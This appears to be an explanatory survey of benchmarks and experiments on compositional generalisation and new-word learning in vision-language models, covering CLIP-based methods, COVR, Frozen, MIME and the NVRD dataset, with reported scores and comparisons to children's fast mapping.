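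Across the 400 unseen pairs of MIT-States, the prediction had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 to the real photographs, compared with 0.29 for the text alone. However, a second estimate, which uses only other kinds of bread instead of an analogy, reached 0.55. Removing the analogy from the full system lowered its AUC on MIT-States by only 0.1 points. The general appearance of bread therefore seems to be about as useful for the prediction as the effect of slicing on a tomato.

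Attributes also remain harder to recognise than objects. On photographs of unseen pairs, the part of the system that identifies attributes was right 27.1% of the time, while the part that identifies objects was right 47.6% of the time. The system had fewer attributes to choose from (115) than objects (245), so the number of options can't explain the difference, though the overlapping labels may explain some of it.

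### Has CLIP already seen the unseen pairs?

As with red cubes, CLIP was almost certainly trained on pictures of sliced apples, so the pair is "unseen" only in the benchmark's own training set. CSP keeps the encoders fixed, which preserves whatever CLIP had already learned about the pair. The improvement on MIT-States from 6.5% for the graph network to 11.0% for CLIP without training on the benchmark could come from a better ability to combine concepts, better image recognition, or earlier exposure to the test pairs, and the scores can't separate these explanations.

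All the CLIP-based methods start with what CLIP has already learned, so improvements over plain CLIP must come from what they add. Training only on other pairs raised the best accuracy on C-GQA's unseen pairs from 25.0% to 42.8%. This shows that training on some combinations helps with others, but not that a model could recognise a combination absent from all its training data.

The older models are a cleaner test in this respect. Naeem and colleagues started with an image recogniser trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by object, so the recogniser had not learned from captions that name attributes. Their best accuracy on the unseen pairs of MIT-States was 28.0%. But that recogniser was also much weaker than CLIP, so the comparison doesn't show how much CLIP gains from earlier exposure.

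### Finding objects with a new pair of attributes

*Decomposed Vision-Language Alignment for Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Segmentation* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent form of the test that requires more than a label. In segmentation, a model receives a description and has to mark the pixels of every object that fits it, which requires binding when a picture contains several objects.

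Their main source of photographs is PACO, a dataset that records the colour, material, pattern and transparency of everyday objects. They withhold pairs of attributes instead of attribute-object pairs. For instance, a model might learn "red" and "wooden" separately and then have to find an object that is both. They randomly choose a tenth of the possible attribute pairs as seen and treat the rest as unseen.

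Training descriptions name the object alone, with one attribute or, for seen pairs only, with both attributes. Objects with an unseen pair can apparently still appear in training, described by one attribute at a time. If so, training includes such objects but not their full descriptions, much as gSCAN does with yellow squares.

The score is average precision, which rewards a model for finding the right objects with accurate outlines and penalises false detections. SAM 3, a general-purpose segmentation model from 2025, scored 42.2 on seen pairs and 37.9 on unseen ones after training on this split. The researchers raised these scores to 43.2 and 39.2 by changing the model to process the object and each attribute separately and to require a match on all of them. SAM 3 had already trained on a lot of other data, so, as with CLIP, the unseen pairs may not have been new to it.

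The drop was much larger on a second dataset, of buildings in satellite images. SAM 3 scored 15.0 on seen combinations of roof type and building use, but only 4.0 on unseen ones. The modified version scored 16.8 and 7.1. Training included only four combinations, and each roof type appeared with a single use. For example, every flat roof was on an industrial building. This resembles SQOOP with one partner per character, because a model can learn to treat the two attributes as one. PACO's random tenth gives the attributes more varied partners, which may partly explain the much smaller gap there.

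## COVR: held-out question types over photographs

COVR, a dataset from 2021, withholds whole types of question about photographs, whereas earlier experiments withheld pairs or triples of words from captions. Researchers can withhold larger combinations from captions and questions than from two-word labels, because captions and questions can also cover what people are doing, where things are and how many there are.

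### New pairs and triples in captions

*Learning to generalize to new compositions in image understanding* (Atzmon, Berant and colleagues, 2016) reduced the captions in COCO to triples of subject, relation and object, such as "man riding horse". It split the photographs so that no triple occurred in both training and test, but every subject and object in the test also appeared in training.

They compared two models. One was Show, Attend and Tell, a leading captioning network at the time, which they retrained to produce triples. The other was much simpler. It gives each possible triple of subject *s*, relation *r* and object *o* a score:

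score = *w*₁*f*₁(*s*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*o*) + *w*₃*f*₃(*r*) + *w*₄*f*₄(*s*, *r*) + *w*₅*f*₅(*r*, *o*)

The first three terms measure how well each part fits the image, and the last two measure how common each pair of words was in training. Training sets the weights *w*. The model can't memorise "man riding horse" as a unit because no term covers the whole triple.

On COCO's ordinary split, the network's first answer was right for 9.4% of the photographs and the simple model's for 10.6%. On new triples, the network fell to 0.85% and the simple model to 6.0%. The network had fitted its training triples better than the simple model had (15% against 8.3%), and making it smaller didn't close the gap on new triples.

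The simple model did best when it guessed the relation from the names of the two objects, and worse when it used their positions instead, so its advantage doesn't mean that it was good at seeing relations. All these scores are low because an answer had to match a triple from a human caption exactly. When the researchers checked 100 of the simple model's answers by hand, 32 were true of the image.

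Nikolaus, Abdou and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Generalization in Image Captioning*, tested whole sentences. They withheld 24 pairs, such as "black cat", "big truck" and a man eating, by removing every training photograph with one of the pairs in any of its five captions. At test time, a model wrote five captions for each photograph and succeeded if at least one contained the pair, with the adjective or verb attached to the right noun. Synonyms also counted.

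Two captioning networks succeeded on 3.0% and 6.5% of the photographs. The better one reached only 33.3% even after training on all of COCO, because a caption can mention many other things. Even among the five human captions for each photograph, only 1.57 mentioned the pair on average. For photographs where all five did, the fully trained network succeeded 75.2% of the time.

Many of the captions that failed the test still described the photograph accurately. For example, one network wrote "white and green airplane" where the test required "small plane". The researchers therefore also tried a ranking model, which scores how well existing captions fit a photograph, much as a dual encoder does. It had to pick out the right captions from those of 1,000 other photographs, each of which mentioned one of the two concepts but not both. It scored 46.3% on concept pairs withheld from training and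 47.0% when training included them.

Nikolaus and colleagues concluded that the problem lay mainly in generating language, because the captioning networks gave a low probability to word combinations absent from training. The ranking result supports this, though not conclusively, because captions of other photographs usually differ from the correct caption in many ways. A model could therefore often find the correct caption by recognising the rest of the scene.

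They then built a network that both writes and ranks captions. Reordering its candidate captions with the ranking part raised its score from 6.5% to 13.2%. It scored highest on the colours of inanimate things, at 26.0%, but only about 1% on sizes. An object's size in a photograph depends on its distance from the camera, and a big mouse is big only compared with other mice. The fully trained network scored 33.3% on the sizes of inanimate things, but the researchers suspect that it had simply learned which objects people tend to call big, such as trucks.

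### Meta-learning for new pairs

Xu, Kordjamshidi and Chai (2023), in *MetaReVision*, turned the same 24 pairs into a fill-in-the-blank test. The model had to predict both words of a pair from the photograph and the rest of the caption. They made two versions, CompCOCO and CompFlickr, from two collections of captioned photographs. The networks, VL-BERT and LXMERT, started from random weights, so the withheld pairs were new to them.

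Xu and colleagues tried to improve the networks with meta-learning, which trains a model to learn quickly from a few examples. Xu's thesis, *Grounded Compositional Concept Learning*, also calls the method MetaVL and describes training as a series of many small episodes. Each episode has a support set for learning the separate concepts and a query set for testing their combination. If the query is "white truck", the support set might include captions about a white van and a coloured truck.

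In each episode, the network first updates its weights θ on the support set *S*:

θ′ = θ − α∇*L*(θ, *S*)

Here *L* is the network's error and α is the size of the step. Training then adjusts the original weights θ so that the updated weights θ′ do well on the query. The aim is to find original weights that let the network learn "white truck" from a few examples of "white" and "truck".

At test time, MetaReVision searches the training set for four concepts similar to the hidden words. It makes 20 updates on those examples, then fills the blanks using only words from them. On the new pairs in CompCOCO, this raised VL-BERT's accuracy from 7.7% to 13.5% and LXMERT's from 8.1% to 13.8%. Accuracy on familiar pairs stayed at about 32% for VL-BERT and 34% for LXMERT, so most of the gap between familiar and new pairs remained.

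Nearly all of VL-BERT's improvement came from adjectives and verbs, where its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 31.9%. Its accuracy on nouns stayed at about 51%. Part of the improvement may come from the shorter list of possible answers. When the search could return the same concept more than once, which made the right word less likely to be on the list, VL-BERT scored only 11.2%. For "blue bus", the search found similar vehicles but nothing blue.

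### From scene graphs to questions

For photographs, Bogin and colleagues replaced CLEVR's lists of objects with scene graphs. A scene graph lists the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. For example, it might include a man with the attribute "standing", a wine bottle linked to him by the relation "uncorking", and the corkscrew he is using. COVR takes its scene graphs from GQA, which cleaned up Visual Genome's annotations, and imSitu, which has photographs of a wide range of actions.

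A program picks a small part of a scene graph, finds related photographs and fills in one of 15 question templates. Each question comes with a program that computes its answer, as in CLEVR. For "How many images contain exactly 2 books that are on wood table?", the program has seven steps:

1. Find all the tables.
2. Keep the wooden ones.
3. Find all the books.
4. Keep the books that are on those tables.
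5. Group these books by photograph.
6. Keep the photographs with exactly two of them.
7. Count the photographs.

Most COVR questions come with five photographs. This allows questions that would make little sense for a single picture, which gives experimenters more question types to withhold from training. COVR has 640 different programs if all nouns, attributes and relations are treated as interchangeable, compared with 79 in GQA, whose questions are about one photograph each. COVR has about 262,000 questions and 89,000 photographs.

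### Photographs that block shortcuts

Suppose a question is about a man who is catching a frisbee and wearing jeans. If only one of the photographs shows a man, a model can find him without checking the frisbee or the jeans. COVR therefore adds distracting photographs that match the description except for one or two details. One might show a man in shorts holding a frisbee, and another might show a woman in jeans catching a frisbee.

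Choosing these photographs was harder than choosing distractors in a simulated world. A woman using a phone is usually holding it too, so her photograph would be a bad distractor for "woman holding phone". Bogin and colleagues labelled more than 6,000 pairs of words by hand and trained a language model to judge which descriptions exclude each other.

Scene graphs are also incomplete. If people labelled only three of the apples in a photograph of a full fruit bowl, the program would count three. To detect such cases, the researchers trained an image-text model to recognise simple descriptions, then blanked out the labelled apples and checked whether the model still found any. This check missed some errors. In a sample of 40 questions that crowd workers had rejected, missing labels caused about half of the rejections.

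COVR also balances its answers. About three quarters of the training questions appear at least twice, with different photographs and different answers, so their wording alone doesn't determine the answer.

The main model was VisualBERT, pretrained on images and text and then trained on COVR. The researchers adapted it to process each photograph with the question and then combine the results. On the ordinary test set, with every question type included in training, it scored 67.6%, compared with 44.8% for a text-only baseline. When they replaced the distracting photographs in training with random ones, its score fell by 10.7 points to 56.9%, losing almost half of its lead over the text-only baseline.

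Random distractors raised scores in ReaSCAN because they made the test easier, whereas in COVR only the training became easier and the test stayed the same. The drop in COVR scores therefore suggests that a model learns to check a whole description only if checking part of it leads to wrong answers during training.

### Two ways to withhold a question type

Because each question has a program, an experimenter can select questions by what they require, such as counting or checking an attribute. Some of COVR's ten zero-shot splits withhold a combination of two properties. In one, training includes counting ("There are 3 dogs") and attributes ("What is the black dog holding?"), but never together. The test uses statements such as "There are 3 black dogs". Other splits withhold an entire template whose parts appear in other templates.

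Each of the 11 few-shot splits removes all but 250 of the training examples that have a given property. One split removes about 16,700 comparison questions, such as "There are less boats that are on water than surfboards that are on water", so the model has to learn "more", "less" and "same number" from the 250 that remain.

COVR's generalisation score compares the tested model with the text-only baseline and with an unrestricted model trained on the same amount of data:

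generalisation score = (model − text-only) / (same-size unrestricted model − text-only)

A score of 100% means that withholding the questions did not lower performance, and a score below 0% means that the tested model did worse than the text-only baseline.

Take the split described earlier, in which training contains the word "all" and long descriptions but never the two together. The text-only baseline scored 50.8%, the tested model 57.7% and the unrestricted model 77.3%:

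(57.7 − 50.8) / (77.3 − 50.8) = 6.9 / 26.5 = 26%

The tested model scored about seven points higher than the text-only baseline, which is only about a quarter of the gain ordinary training would have given it.

These are the results for all ten zero-shot splits, with the generalisation scores calculated from the published accuracies:

| What training leaves out | Example from the test | Text-only | Tested model | Unrestricted model | Generalisation score |
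|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| certain pairs of words | No men wearing jeans are standing | 47.5% | 69.3% | 71.0% | 93% |
| counting with an attribute | There are 3 black dogs | 41.2% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 82% |
| counting with a complex description | There are two children cleaning the path with a broom | 40.5% | 74.1% | 82.2% | 81% |
| whether several things share an attribute | Do all dogs have the same color? | 50.4% | 71.2% | 76.9% | 78% |
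| "the same color" | Do all chairs have the same color? | 49.8% | 66.0% | 71.2% | 76% |
| a fifth of all program structures | various | 43.8% | 49.5% | 61.5% | 32% |
| "all" with a long description | All computer mice that are on a mouse pad are black | 50.8% | 57.7% | 77.3% | 26% |
| true-or-false statements about a number | There are two people next to a tree | 49.8% | 41.7% | 77.6% | below 0% |
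| a choice between two objects | The man is carrying a bag or a box? | 52.0% | 1.6% | 62.6% | below 0% |
| yes-or-no questions about an attribute | Is the towel that is on a floor pink? | 49.6% | 0.0% | 75.4% | below 0% |

### New words and new structures

VisualBERT generalised best to new pairs of words. COVR randomly picked 65 pairs and removed every training question that contained both words of a pair, but kept at least 50 occurrences of each word. VisualBERT's average generalisation score over three such random selections was about 93%.

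Captioning networks had done badly on new word pairs, but they had to produce the pairs. In COVR, the question already contains the pair, so the model only has to recognise what the pair refers to, as in the ranking test. The split is also less strict than those for captions because it removes questions but not photographs, so men in jeans can still appear in training images. VisualBERT's earlier training on captions may also have included the pair.

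New structures were harder, and the score was only 32% when the researchers withheld a random fifth of the programs. Generalisation scores were 70% or less on 10 of the 21 zero-shot and few-shot splits.

Bogin and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to combine large structures than small ones. This fits the result for "all", but not the 81% for counting with complex descriptions. They say it isn't clear what makes some combinations easier, and leave this for future work.

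In the few-shot splits, the model generalised better when it had seen many similar questions. Its generalisation score was 18% with only 250 examples of quantifiers of any kind ("all", "some" and "no"), but 76% when only "all" was rare. The score was 14% when every kind of comparison was rare, but 95% when only comparisons with "more" were.

The researchers also varied the number of examples in two splits. Fifty examples made almost no difference. Most of the improvement came between 125 and 2,500, and further examples helped less and less. The researchers contrast this with people, who can learn a new skill from a handful of examples. The examples in these splits were used for training, though, rather than given in a prompt.

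A second network, ViLBERT, scored similarly to VisualBERT on most splits. But on "all" with a long description, its generalisation score was 54%, about twice VisualBERT's, and when "all" was rare, it scored 43% to VisualBERT's 76%. The score for a single split may therefore depend a good deal on the model.

### Answers of the wrong type

VisualBERT got every yes-or-no question about an attribute wrong. Random guesses of "yes" or "no" would have been right about half the time, so the model must have been giving some other kind of answer.

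Training probably encouraged this, because it still included questions such as "Is the table that is under donuts dark or tan?", which begin similarly but require an attribute as the answer. When later asked "Is the towel that is on a floor pink?", the model may have answered with a colour. The 1.6% on choices between two objects probably has a similar cause, since picking either object at random would score about 50%. ViLBERT scored 0.0% and 2.0% on these two splits.

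The text-only baseline did better because it had apparently trained on every question type, including the withheld ones. It had therefore learned what kind of answer to give, even without the image of the towel.

These are real failures to generalise, since a person would know from the question that the answer is "yes" or "no". But the scores don't show whether the models could recognise a pink towel. To find out, an experimenter could restrict the model to answers that fit the question, or score the type of answer separately from its content.

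Results on two few-shot splits also suggest that models have difficulty with unfamiliar answers. The generalisation score was 92% when the number 3 was rare in questions but common as an answer, and about zero when it was rare in both. Transformers tested on gSCAN had a similar weakness with new patterns of action.

### Questions in people's own words

The templates produce some awkward English, so Bogin and colleagues paid crowd workers to reword all the test questions. "Is the person that is wearing a yellow jacket skiing?" became "Is the person in the yellow jacket skiing?" VisualBERT, trained on the original wording, scored 57.9% on the reworded questions, about ten points lower than on the originals. People scored far higher, at 91.9%.

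New wording also lowered most generalisation scores and made some of the new structures much harder. The score for withheld word pairs fell only from 93% to 88%, but the score for "and" and "or" with 250 training examples fell from 76% to 33%. With 250 training examples of either comparisons or quantifiers, the model did worse than the text-only baseline.

Part of the drop comes from rewordings that changed the question's meaning. One original question was about how many images had mushrooms on a pizza on a table. The reworded version was "The pizza on the table - how many mushrooms are on it?", which would usually have a different answer. On questions about how many images contain something, VisualBERT's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 46.0%.

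### Language models that write programs

Later researchers tested language models on COVR with only a few examples. *Modular Visual Question Answering via Code Generation* (Subramanian, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a language model turns each question into a short Python program, which calls image models to answer simpler questions. One COVR question is whether the train next to a platform and the train near the snow are the same colour. The program finds the photograph that best fits each description, gets the colour of the train in each, and compares the two.

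The researchers wrote programs for 50 training questions and put the six most relevant ones in each prompt. The system scored 50.7% on the reworded test questions. A similar system without programs, which answered from captions of all the photographs at once, scored 45.8%. VisualBERT scored higher, at 57.9%, but it had trained on about 248,000 questions. On the development set, programs helped most when there were many photographs. They raised accuracy from 46.9% to 53.4% with five photographs, but from 51.5% to 53.3% with two.

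Subramanian and colleagues examined 100 of the system's errors. The program was wrong in 14 cases. Mistakes in interpreting the photographs were more common, including 31 cases in which the captions left out the relevant details. In 14 cases the system's answer was arguably correct, and in 16 the official answer was unclear or wrong, so a perfect score on COVR is not realistic.

*Recursive Visual Programming* (2023) also used COVR, with GPT-3.5 writing the programs from eight examples in the prompt. Both systems used COVR as an ordinary test, without its compositional splits. The language models in both are now several generations old, so the results provide little evidence of how well current models would do.

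## Learning a new object name from one or a few examples

Fifty training examples made little difference in the few-shot tests of gSCAN and COVR, but a child can get a first idea of what a word means from a single sentence. Researchers often use this ability as the standard when testing how models learn new names.

### Fast mapping in children

In 1978, the psychologists Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett introduced three-year-olds to "chromium" as a colour word. *Remembering New Words* (Wojcik, 2013) describes the experiment. An adult said, "Bring me the chromium one. Not the red one, the chromium one." The colour was olive, as *Little evidence for Fast Mapping (FM) in adults* notes. Seven to ten days later, 8 of the 19 children showed they understood the word when choosing among nine objects. After another ten weeks, the children heard the word twice more, and 10 of the 19 then passed a second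 round of tests.

The contrast with "red" was a strong hint that "chromium" meant a colour. Children often get weaker hints. *Prior Exposure and Toddlers’ Sleep-Related Memory for Novel Words* gives the example of a child who hears "Look at the quokka" and sees a kangaroo, a koala, a wombat and one unfamiliar animal. Children usually pick the unfamiliar animal because they assume that each object has only one name, which psychologists call mutual exclusivity.

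Picking out the object that a new word refers to is easier than remembering the word later. In one study that Wojcik reviews, about 70% of three-year-olds understood a new word immediately after hearing it, but only about 30% did a week later and 10% a month later. When the experimenter shook the object, repeated the name and had the children say it, just over 60% still knew the word after a month.

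Some memory tests are also too easy because the other objects are familiar, and children may choose the newly named object simply because they are drawn to novelty. When the other objects were equally new, two-year-olds failed the test after only five minutes, unless an adult had named the object directly. Fast mapping is therefore only the first stage of learning a word, and most tests of models measure only this stage.

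### An agent that hears a name once

Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020), in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, built an agent that can act on an object name after encountering it once. The agent moves around a simulated 3D room containing three everyday objects, such as a cup, a teddy bear and a vase. When it looks at an object, it receives a sentence such as "This is a dax." After it has seen all three, the program moves the objects and the agent to new places and gives an instruction such as "Pick up a dax." The agent gets a reward if it lifts the right object.

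The program assigns the nonsense names at random in every episode, so a teddy bear may be a "dax" in one episode and a "blicket" in the next. Storing the names in the network's weights would be useless. The agent has to learn a general way to remember which name belongs to which object until the episode ends.

Its memory stores words and sights together but keeps them in separate columns:

1. While the agent looks at an object and receives "This is a dax", the memory stores one vector for the words and another for the view.
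2. The same happens at every moment of the episode, so each object usually has several entries from different angles.
3. When the agent receives "Pick up a dax", it computes a query vector and compares it with all the stored word vectors.
4. The memory returns the views that belong to the closest matches.
5. The agent uses these views to find the object in the rearranged room.

Hill and colleagues compared this design with three others after a billion training steps. Guessing would score 33%.

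| Type of memory | Success rate |
|---|---|
| a single running summary of the episode | 61% |
| a list of entries that mix words and sights in one vector | 64% |
| a transformer that can attend to the whole episode | 98% |
| separate columns for words and sights | 98% |

Results for the first two designs varied widely between runs. The transformer did as well as the special memory, probably because it can also learn to use words to look up what it has seen. But when the researchers limited both to the last 100 steps, about the length of an episode, the transformer fell to 73% while the special memory stayed at 98%.

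During training, all four agents also had to reconstruct the current image and words from their internal state. Without this extra task, none did better than guessing. The reward alone was apparently too weak a signal for them to learn what to remember.

The number of training objects also mattered. After training with 20 objects, the agent was almost perfect on ten objects it had never seen. Its success fell somewhat when it trained with fewer, but the drop was large only with three (a boat, a book and a bottle). As in SQOOP with one partner per character, a narrow solution was enough in training. The agent could succeed by learning to tell these three objects apart, which doesn't help with a new one.

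After training in rooms with three objects, the agent was less reliable in rooms with more. It succeeded about 70% of the time with five objects and 50% with eight. Random guessing would succeed 20% and 12.5% of the time, so the agent was still using the names, but what it learned was partly specific to rooms with three objects.

Children also apply a new name to other things of the same kind. To test whether the agent could do this, the researchers named one object from each of three unfamiliar categories and then asked it to pick up a different object from one of them. It succeeded about 55% of the time, and 88% after training on tasks that required the same kind of generalisation with other categories. Retrieving several views of an object rather than one improved its performance both on this test and with new objects.

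The agent could also combine a new name with words it had learned slowly, as in "Put the dax in the box". It was nearly perfect at this if its training included putting newly named objects somewhere. If it had only practised lifting newly named objects and putting familiar ones in places, it still did much better than chance, which shows compositional generalisation with a word it had only just learned.

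The agent learned each name at once, but it first needed a billion steps to learn how. The method was also less reliable in a second simulated environment, where only two of five training runs mastered the task.

### Frozen: new names in a prompt

Hill's agent practised learning names throughout its training. In *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) asked whether a language model could learn names without such practice. Large language models can already pick up a new word from a written prompt, so the researchers tried to extend this ability to images.

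Their system, Frozen, consists of a language model with 7 billion parameters and an image encoder. The encoder turns each image into two vectors, *i*₁ and *i*₂, of the same kind that the language model uses for words. For an image with a caption of words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training maximises

Σₗ log P(*y*ₗ | *i*₁, *i*₂, *y*₁, …, *y*ₗ₋₁)

Training maximises the log probability of the whole caption, predicted one word at a time. It adjusts only the encoder and leaves the language model unchanged, which gives the system its name. The encoder learns to produce vectors that lead the language model to write the right caption. Adjusting the language model as well made the system worse at answering questions about images, probably because about three million captions are very little compared with the text the language model had already trained on.

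Frozen trained on one image and one caption at a time, but a prompt can contain several images with text between them. To test whether it could learn names from such a prompt, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues used miniImageNet, a standard test of learning from few photographs. They replaced the real names of the categories with nonsense words and called this version Open-Ended miniImageNet. Three numbers describe each prompt:

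- **Ways** are the categories to tell apart. A two-way test might call dogs "dax" and cats "blicket".
- **Inner shots** are the different example pictures of each category. Three inner shots would mean three different dogs and three different cats.
- **Repeats** are the extra times each of these pictures appears in the prompt.

After the examples, the model sees a new picture and has to write the name of the object in it without a list of options. Any other text counts as wrong. For comparison, the table includes results for the same system without the images and for ANIL, an image classifier trained specifically for such tasks.

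| Test | Model | 1 inner shot | 3 inner shots | 5 inner shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two-way (chance 50%) | Frozen | 53.4% | 57.9% | 58.9% |
| | Frozen without images | 48.5% | 46.7% | 45.3% |
| | ANIL | 73.9% | 81.7% | 84.2% |
| five-way (chance 20%) | Frozen | 20.2% | 22.3% | 21.3% |
| | Frozen without images | 18.6% | 19.9% | 19.8% |
| | ANIL | 45.5% | 57.7% | 62.6% |

In the two-way test, Frozen used the images, but only a little. With five examples, it scored almost 14 points above the version without images, but that version scored below chance, presumably because it sometimes wrote neither name. Frozen scored nine points above chance. In the five-way test, it did no better than chance.

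New words were only part of Frozen's difficulty. When the prompt used the real names of the categories, Frozen scored 66% in the two-way test and about 34% in the five-way test, still far below ANIL. It also depended on a sentence at the start of the prompt explaining the task. Without that sentence, it scored 29.0% in the two-way test with one example, because it often wrote something other than one of the names.

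Tsimpoukelli and colleagues report that different examples of a category helped more than repeats of the same one. The difference was tiny in the two-way test with nonsense words, where Frozen scored 58.9% with five different pictures and 58.5% with one picture with five repeats. With real names, the scores were 66% and 63.7%. These results are therefore weak evidence that variety helps, and the benefit was much clearer in Hill's agent.

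### Using the new word in a question

A second test, Fast-VQA, goes beyond naming pictures. The model sees pictures labelled "dax" and "blicket", then has to answer a question that uses at least one of these words about a new photograph showing both kinds of thing. For example, if "dax" means a dog and "blicket" means a cat, the question might be what the dax is doing. The model has to work out that the question is about the dog, then find the answer in the new photograph.

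Frozen answered 7.9% of the questions correctly with five examples of each word, up from 1.6% with none. A version trained without images scored 0.4%. The questions come from Visual Genome, which gives only one accepted answer to each, so a reasonable answer in different words counts as wrong.

When the questions used "dog" and "cat" instead of the nonsense words, Frozen scored 10.5%. It could rarely answer these questions even in ordinary English, so most of its errors had little to do with the new words. The small gap between the two scores also shows that Frozen could use a nonsense word in a sentence nearly as well as a real one, at least for a category it already knew.

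### Do later models use the example images?

Frozen had never been given several images together before the test. Flamingo, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, trained on sequences of images and text from the web, so its training data already resembled a prompt with several examples. Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Watch and Learn* that Flamingo improved greatly at captioning and visual question answering when given a few examples. Such data is now standard in training generative vision-language models, partly because it is supposed to enable in-context learning.

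More examples can raise a model's score even if it doesn't use the images in them. On ordinary visual question answering, four examples in the prompt raised Frozen's accuracy from 29.5% to 38.2%, but they also raised the accuracy of a version with blacked-out images from 26.2% to 33.3%. Most of the benefit came from the text, which shows what kind of question to expect and how to phrase an answer.

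Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, tested how well seven models with 4 to 9 billion parameters could caption a photograph when given similar photographs with their captions. Models trained on mixed sequences of images and text improved with more examples. Those trained on single image-text pairs got worse, and one of them, LLaVA v1.5, scored zero with eight or more examples.

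The researchers then blacked out the example images and kept the captions. Most of the models did about as well as before, and two improved on some of the photographs. In several cases, removing the images altogether improved the captions. This suggests the models learned mainly from the text.

But the models had little need for the example images in this test. The examples were the photographs most similar to the new one, so their captions often nearly described it, and a model could adapt them into a good caption. The models could also write captions already. The result shows that they could do this task without the example images, but not that they are unable to learn from such images when a task requires it.

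Shabtay and colleagues used tasks in which the images are essential. In one, each example shows numbers and gives the result of an unstated calculation, so the model has to work out the calculation and apply it to new numbers. On two tasks from TrueMICL, a benchmark designed for this purpose, they tested Qwen3-VL-8B under four conditions:

| How the model received the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| examples described in text | about 100% |
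| examples as images, which the model first described in text | about 100% |
| examples as images, with an instruction specific to the task | 78.3% |
| examples as images, with a general instruction to look at the examples | 44.8% |

The first two rows show that the model could recognise what was in the images and work out the rule from text. Its difficulty was learning directly from images. The last two rows differ only in the wording of the instruction, so being told what to do accounts for much of the 78.3%.

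### Training without textual shortcuts

Shabtay and colleagues suspected that models had too little training in learning from example images. They built a training set, MIME, with 23,578 puzzles about polygons, abstract shapes, coloured grids, arithmetic and CLEVR scenes. Each puzzle has one to five labelled images and a new image to label. The text never states the rule behind the labels, and a language model that received only the text did little better than chance on average.

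Three models trained on MIME were tested on 11 other tasks with only the general instruction. One of these tasks, Open MI, is a later version of Frozen's naming test.

| Model | Average of 11 tasks, before | After | Open MI, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.3% | 77.4% | 72.1% | 98.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 57.2% | 65.3% | 51.7% | 84.4% |
| Granite-Vision-4.1-4B | 37.7% | 55.7% | 49.2% | 97.0% |

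MIME contains no photographs with invented names, so the improvement on Open MI suggests that the models learned something general about using labelled images. The Open MI scores also show that small models have improved considerably since Frozen, although the two versions of the test differ too much to compare the percentages directly.

A control experiment used the same puzzles but stated the rule in the text. Training on these puzzles raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on TrueMICL, with four examples in the prompt, from 66.6% to 78.9%, while training with the rule hidden raised it to 88.6%. When the text states the rule, the model needs to learn less from the images.

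Retraining an older model, LLaVA-1.5-13B, on its original instruction data plus MIME raised its TrueMICL score from 18.9% to 39.7%. Adding the same number of ordinary conversations about several images instead raised it only to 21.5%, so more practice with several images at once was not enough to produce the larger gain.

Larger models have this problem too. Averaged over the five TrueMICL tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 76.1%, while Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.0% before training on MIME and 76.2% after it. The comparison favours the trained model, though, because MIME and TrueMICL both include arithmetic puzzles and Claude Opus 5 had no special training. The researchers checked that the training and test images look different, but the rules behind the puzzles could still be similar.

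Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, found a case where examples helped large models. They showed models pictures that contradict ordinary expectations, such as a peacock with three legs, which models often said had two. Putting 16 examples in the prompt, half ordinary and half unusual where possible, raised Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy by 27.2 points on the unusual pictures and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. This difference suggests that the examples did more than teach the model how to format its answers, since that should have helped about equally on both kinds of picture.

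Smaller models gained less from the examples, and shuffling the answers in the examples hardly affected these models. Even larger models did not gain an ability they lacked. When the task was to count between 8 and 16 simple shapes, the examples helped with some numbers and made the model worse on others.

These models had already learned what a leg was, and the examples led them to use the picture instead of what they had learned about peacocks. When a model learns a new object name, the link between the word and the object exists only in the prompt. If the object already has a name, the model has to learn that link and also override the name it would normally use.

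### NVRD: new names for familiar and unfamiliar things

Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Would you still call this Dax?* using the Novel Visual References Dataset (NVRD). Frozen's tests gave new names to familiar things such as dogs, but NVRD also includes objects that don't exist, which the researchers created with an image generator.

It has 90 concepts in three groups of 30:

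- **Known** things include a chair, a moose and a corkscrew. The chair, for instance, gets the name "blomwich".
- **Composed** things combine two familiar ones, such as a boar and a toaster, or give a familiar shape an unusual surface, such as a lion with bird feathers.
- **Novel** things resemble nothing in the real world. The researchers designed them by combining descriptions of an outline, materials, structure, surface and colours.

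They then changed each picture in 11 ways, in up to 20 steps that each built on the one before, which produced 19,176 images. Five of the changes affect only the quality, size or colour of the image. The other six alter the texture, background, drawing style or shape, or add or remove parts. The researchers checked 100 pairs of neighbouring steps and found a problem in 18, such as a new part appearing when the program was supposed to remove one.

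In the first test, the prompt contains the original picture with its nonsense name, four similar photographs with one-word captions, and finally a changed version of the original, for which the model has to write the name. Tür and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics3 8B, Molmo2 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

All five models used the new name least often for known things, more often for composed things and most often for novel ones. GPT-4o mini had a particularly strong preference for ordinary names, while Gemini 2.5 Flash used the new names most. The pattern resembles mutual exclusivity in children, who also resist a second name for an object that already has one, but it may not have the same cause. Models are trained on countless pictures of chairs paired with the word "chair", and calling a chair a chair is usually right. The prompt also asks for the name that best describes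 the picture, so "chair" is not an unreasonable answer.

The second comparison includes people as well as models. Each sees the original picture with its new name, then a changed version, and rates from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. Thirty people each judged 80 pairs, and each of the 800 pairs got three ratings.

People's and models' ratings largely depended on the same changes. Adding or removing parts and distorting the shape lowered the ratings much more than changing the colour or background. Children and adults show the same tendency, called the shape bias, when they learn words. Across types of change, steps and groups of objects, the correlation between the models' and people's ratings ranged from 0.74 for Idefics3 to 0.92 for GPT-4o mini.

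These correlations compare only the order of the ratings, so they can be high even if a model's ratings are far higher than people's, as most models' were. After ten steps of removing parts or distorting the shape, people's average rating was below 3, meaning they rejected the name, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

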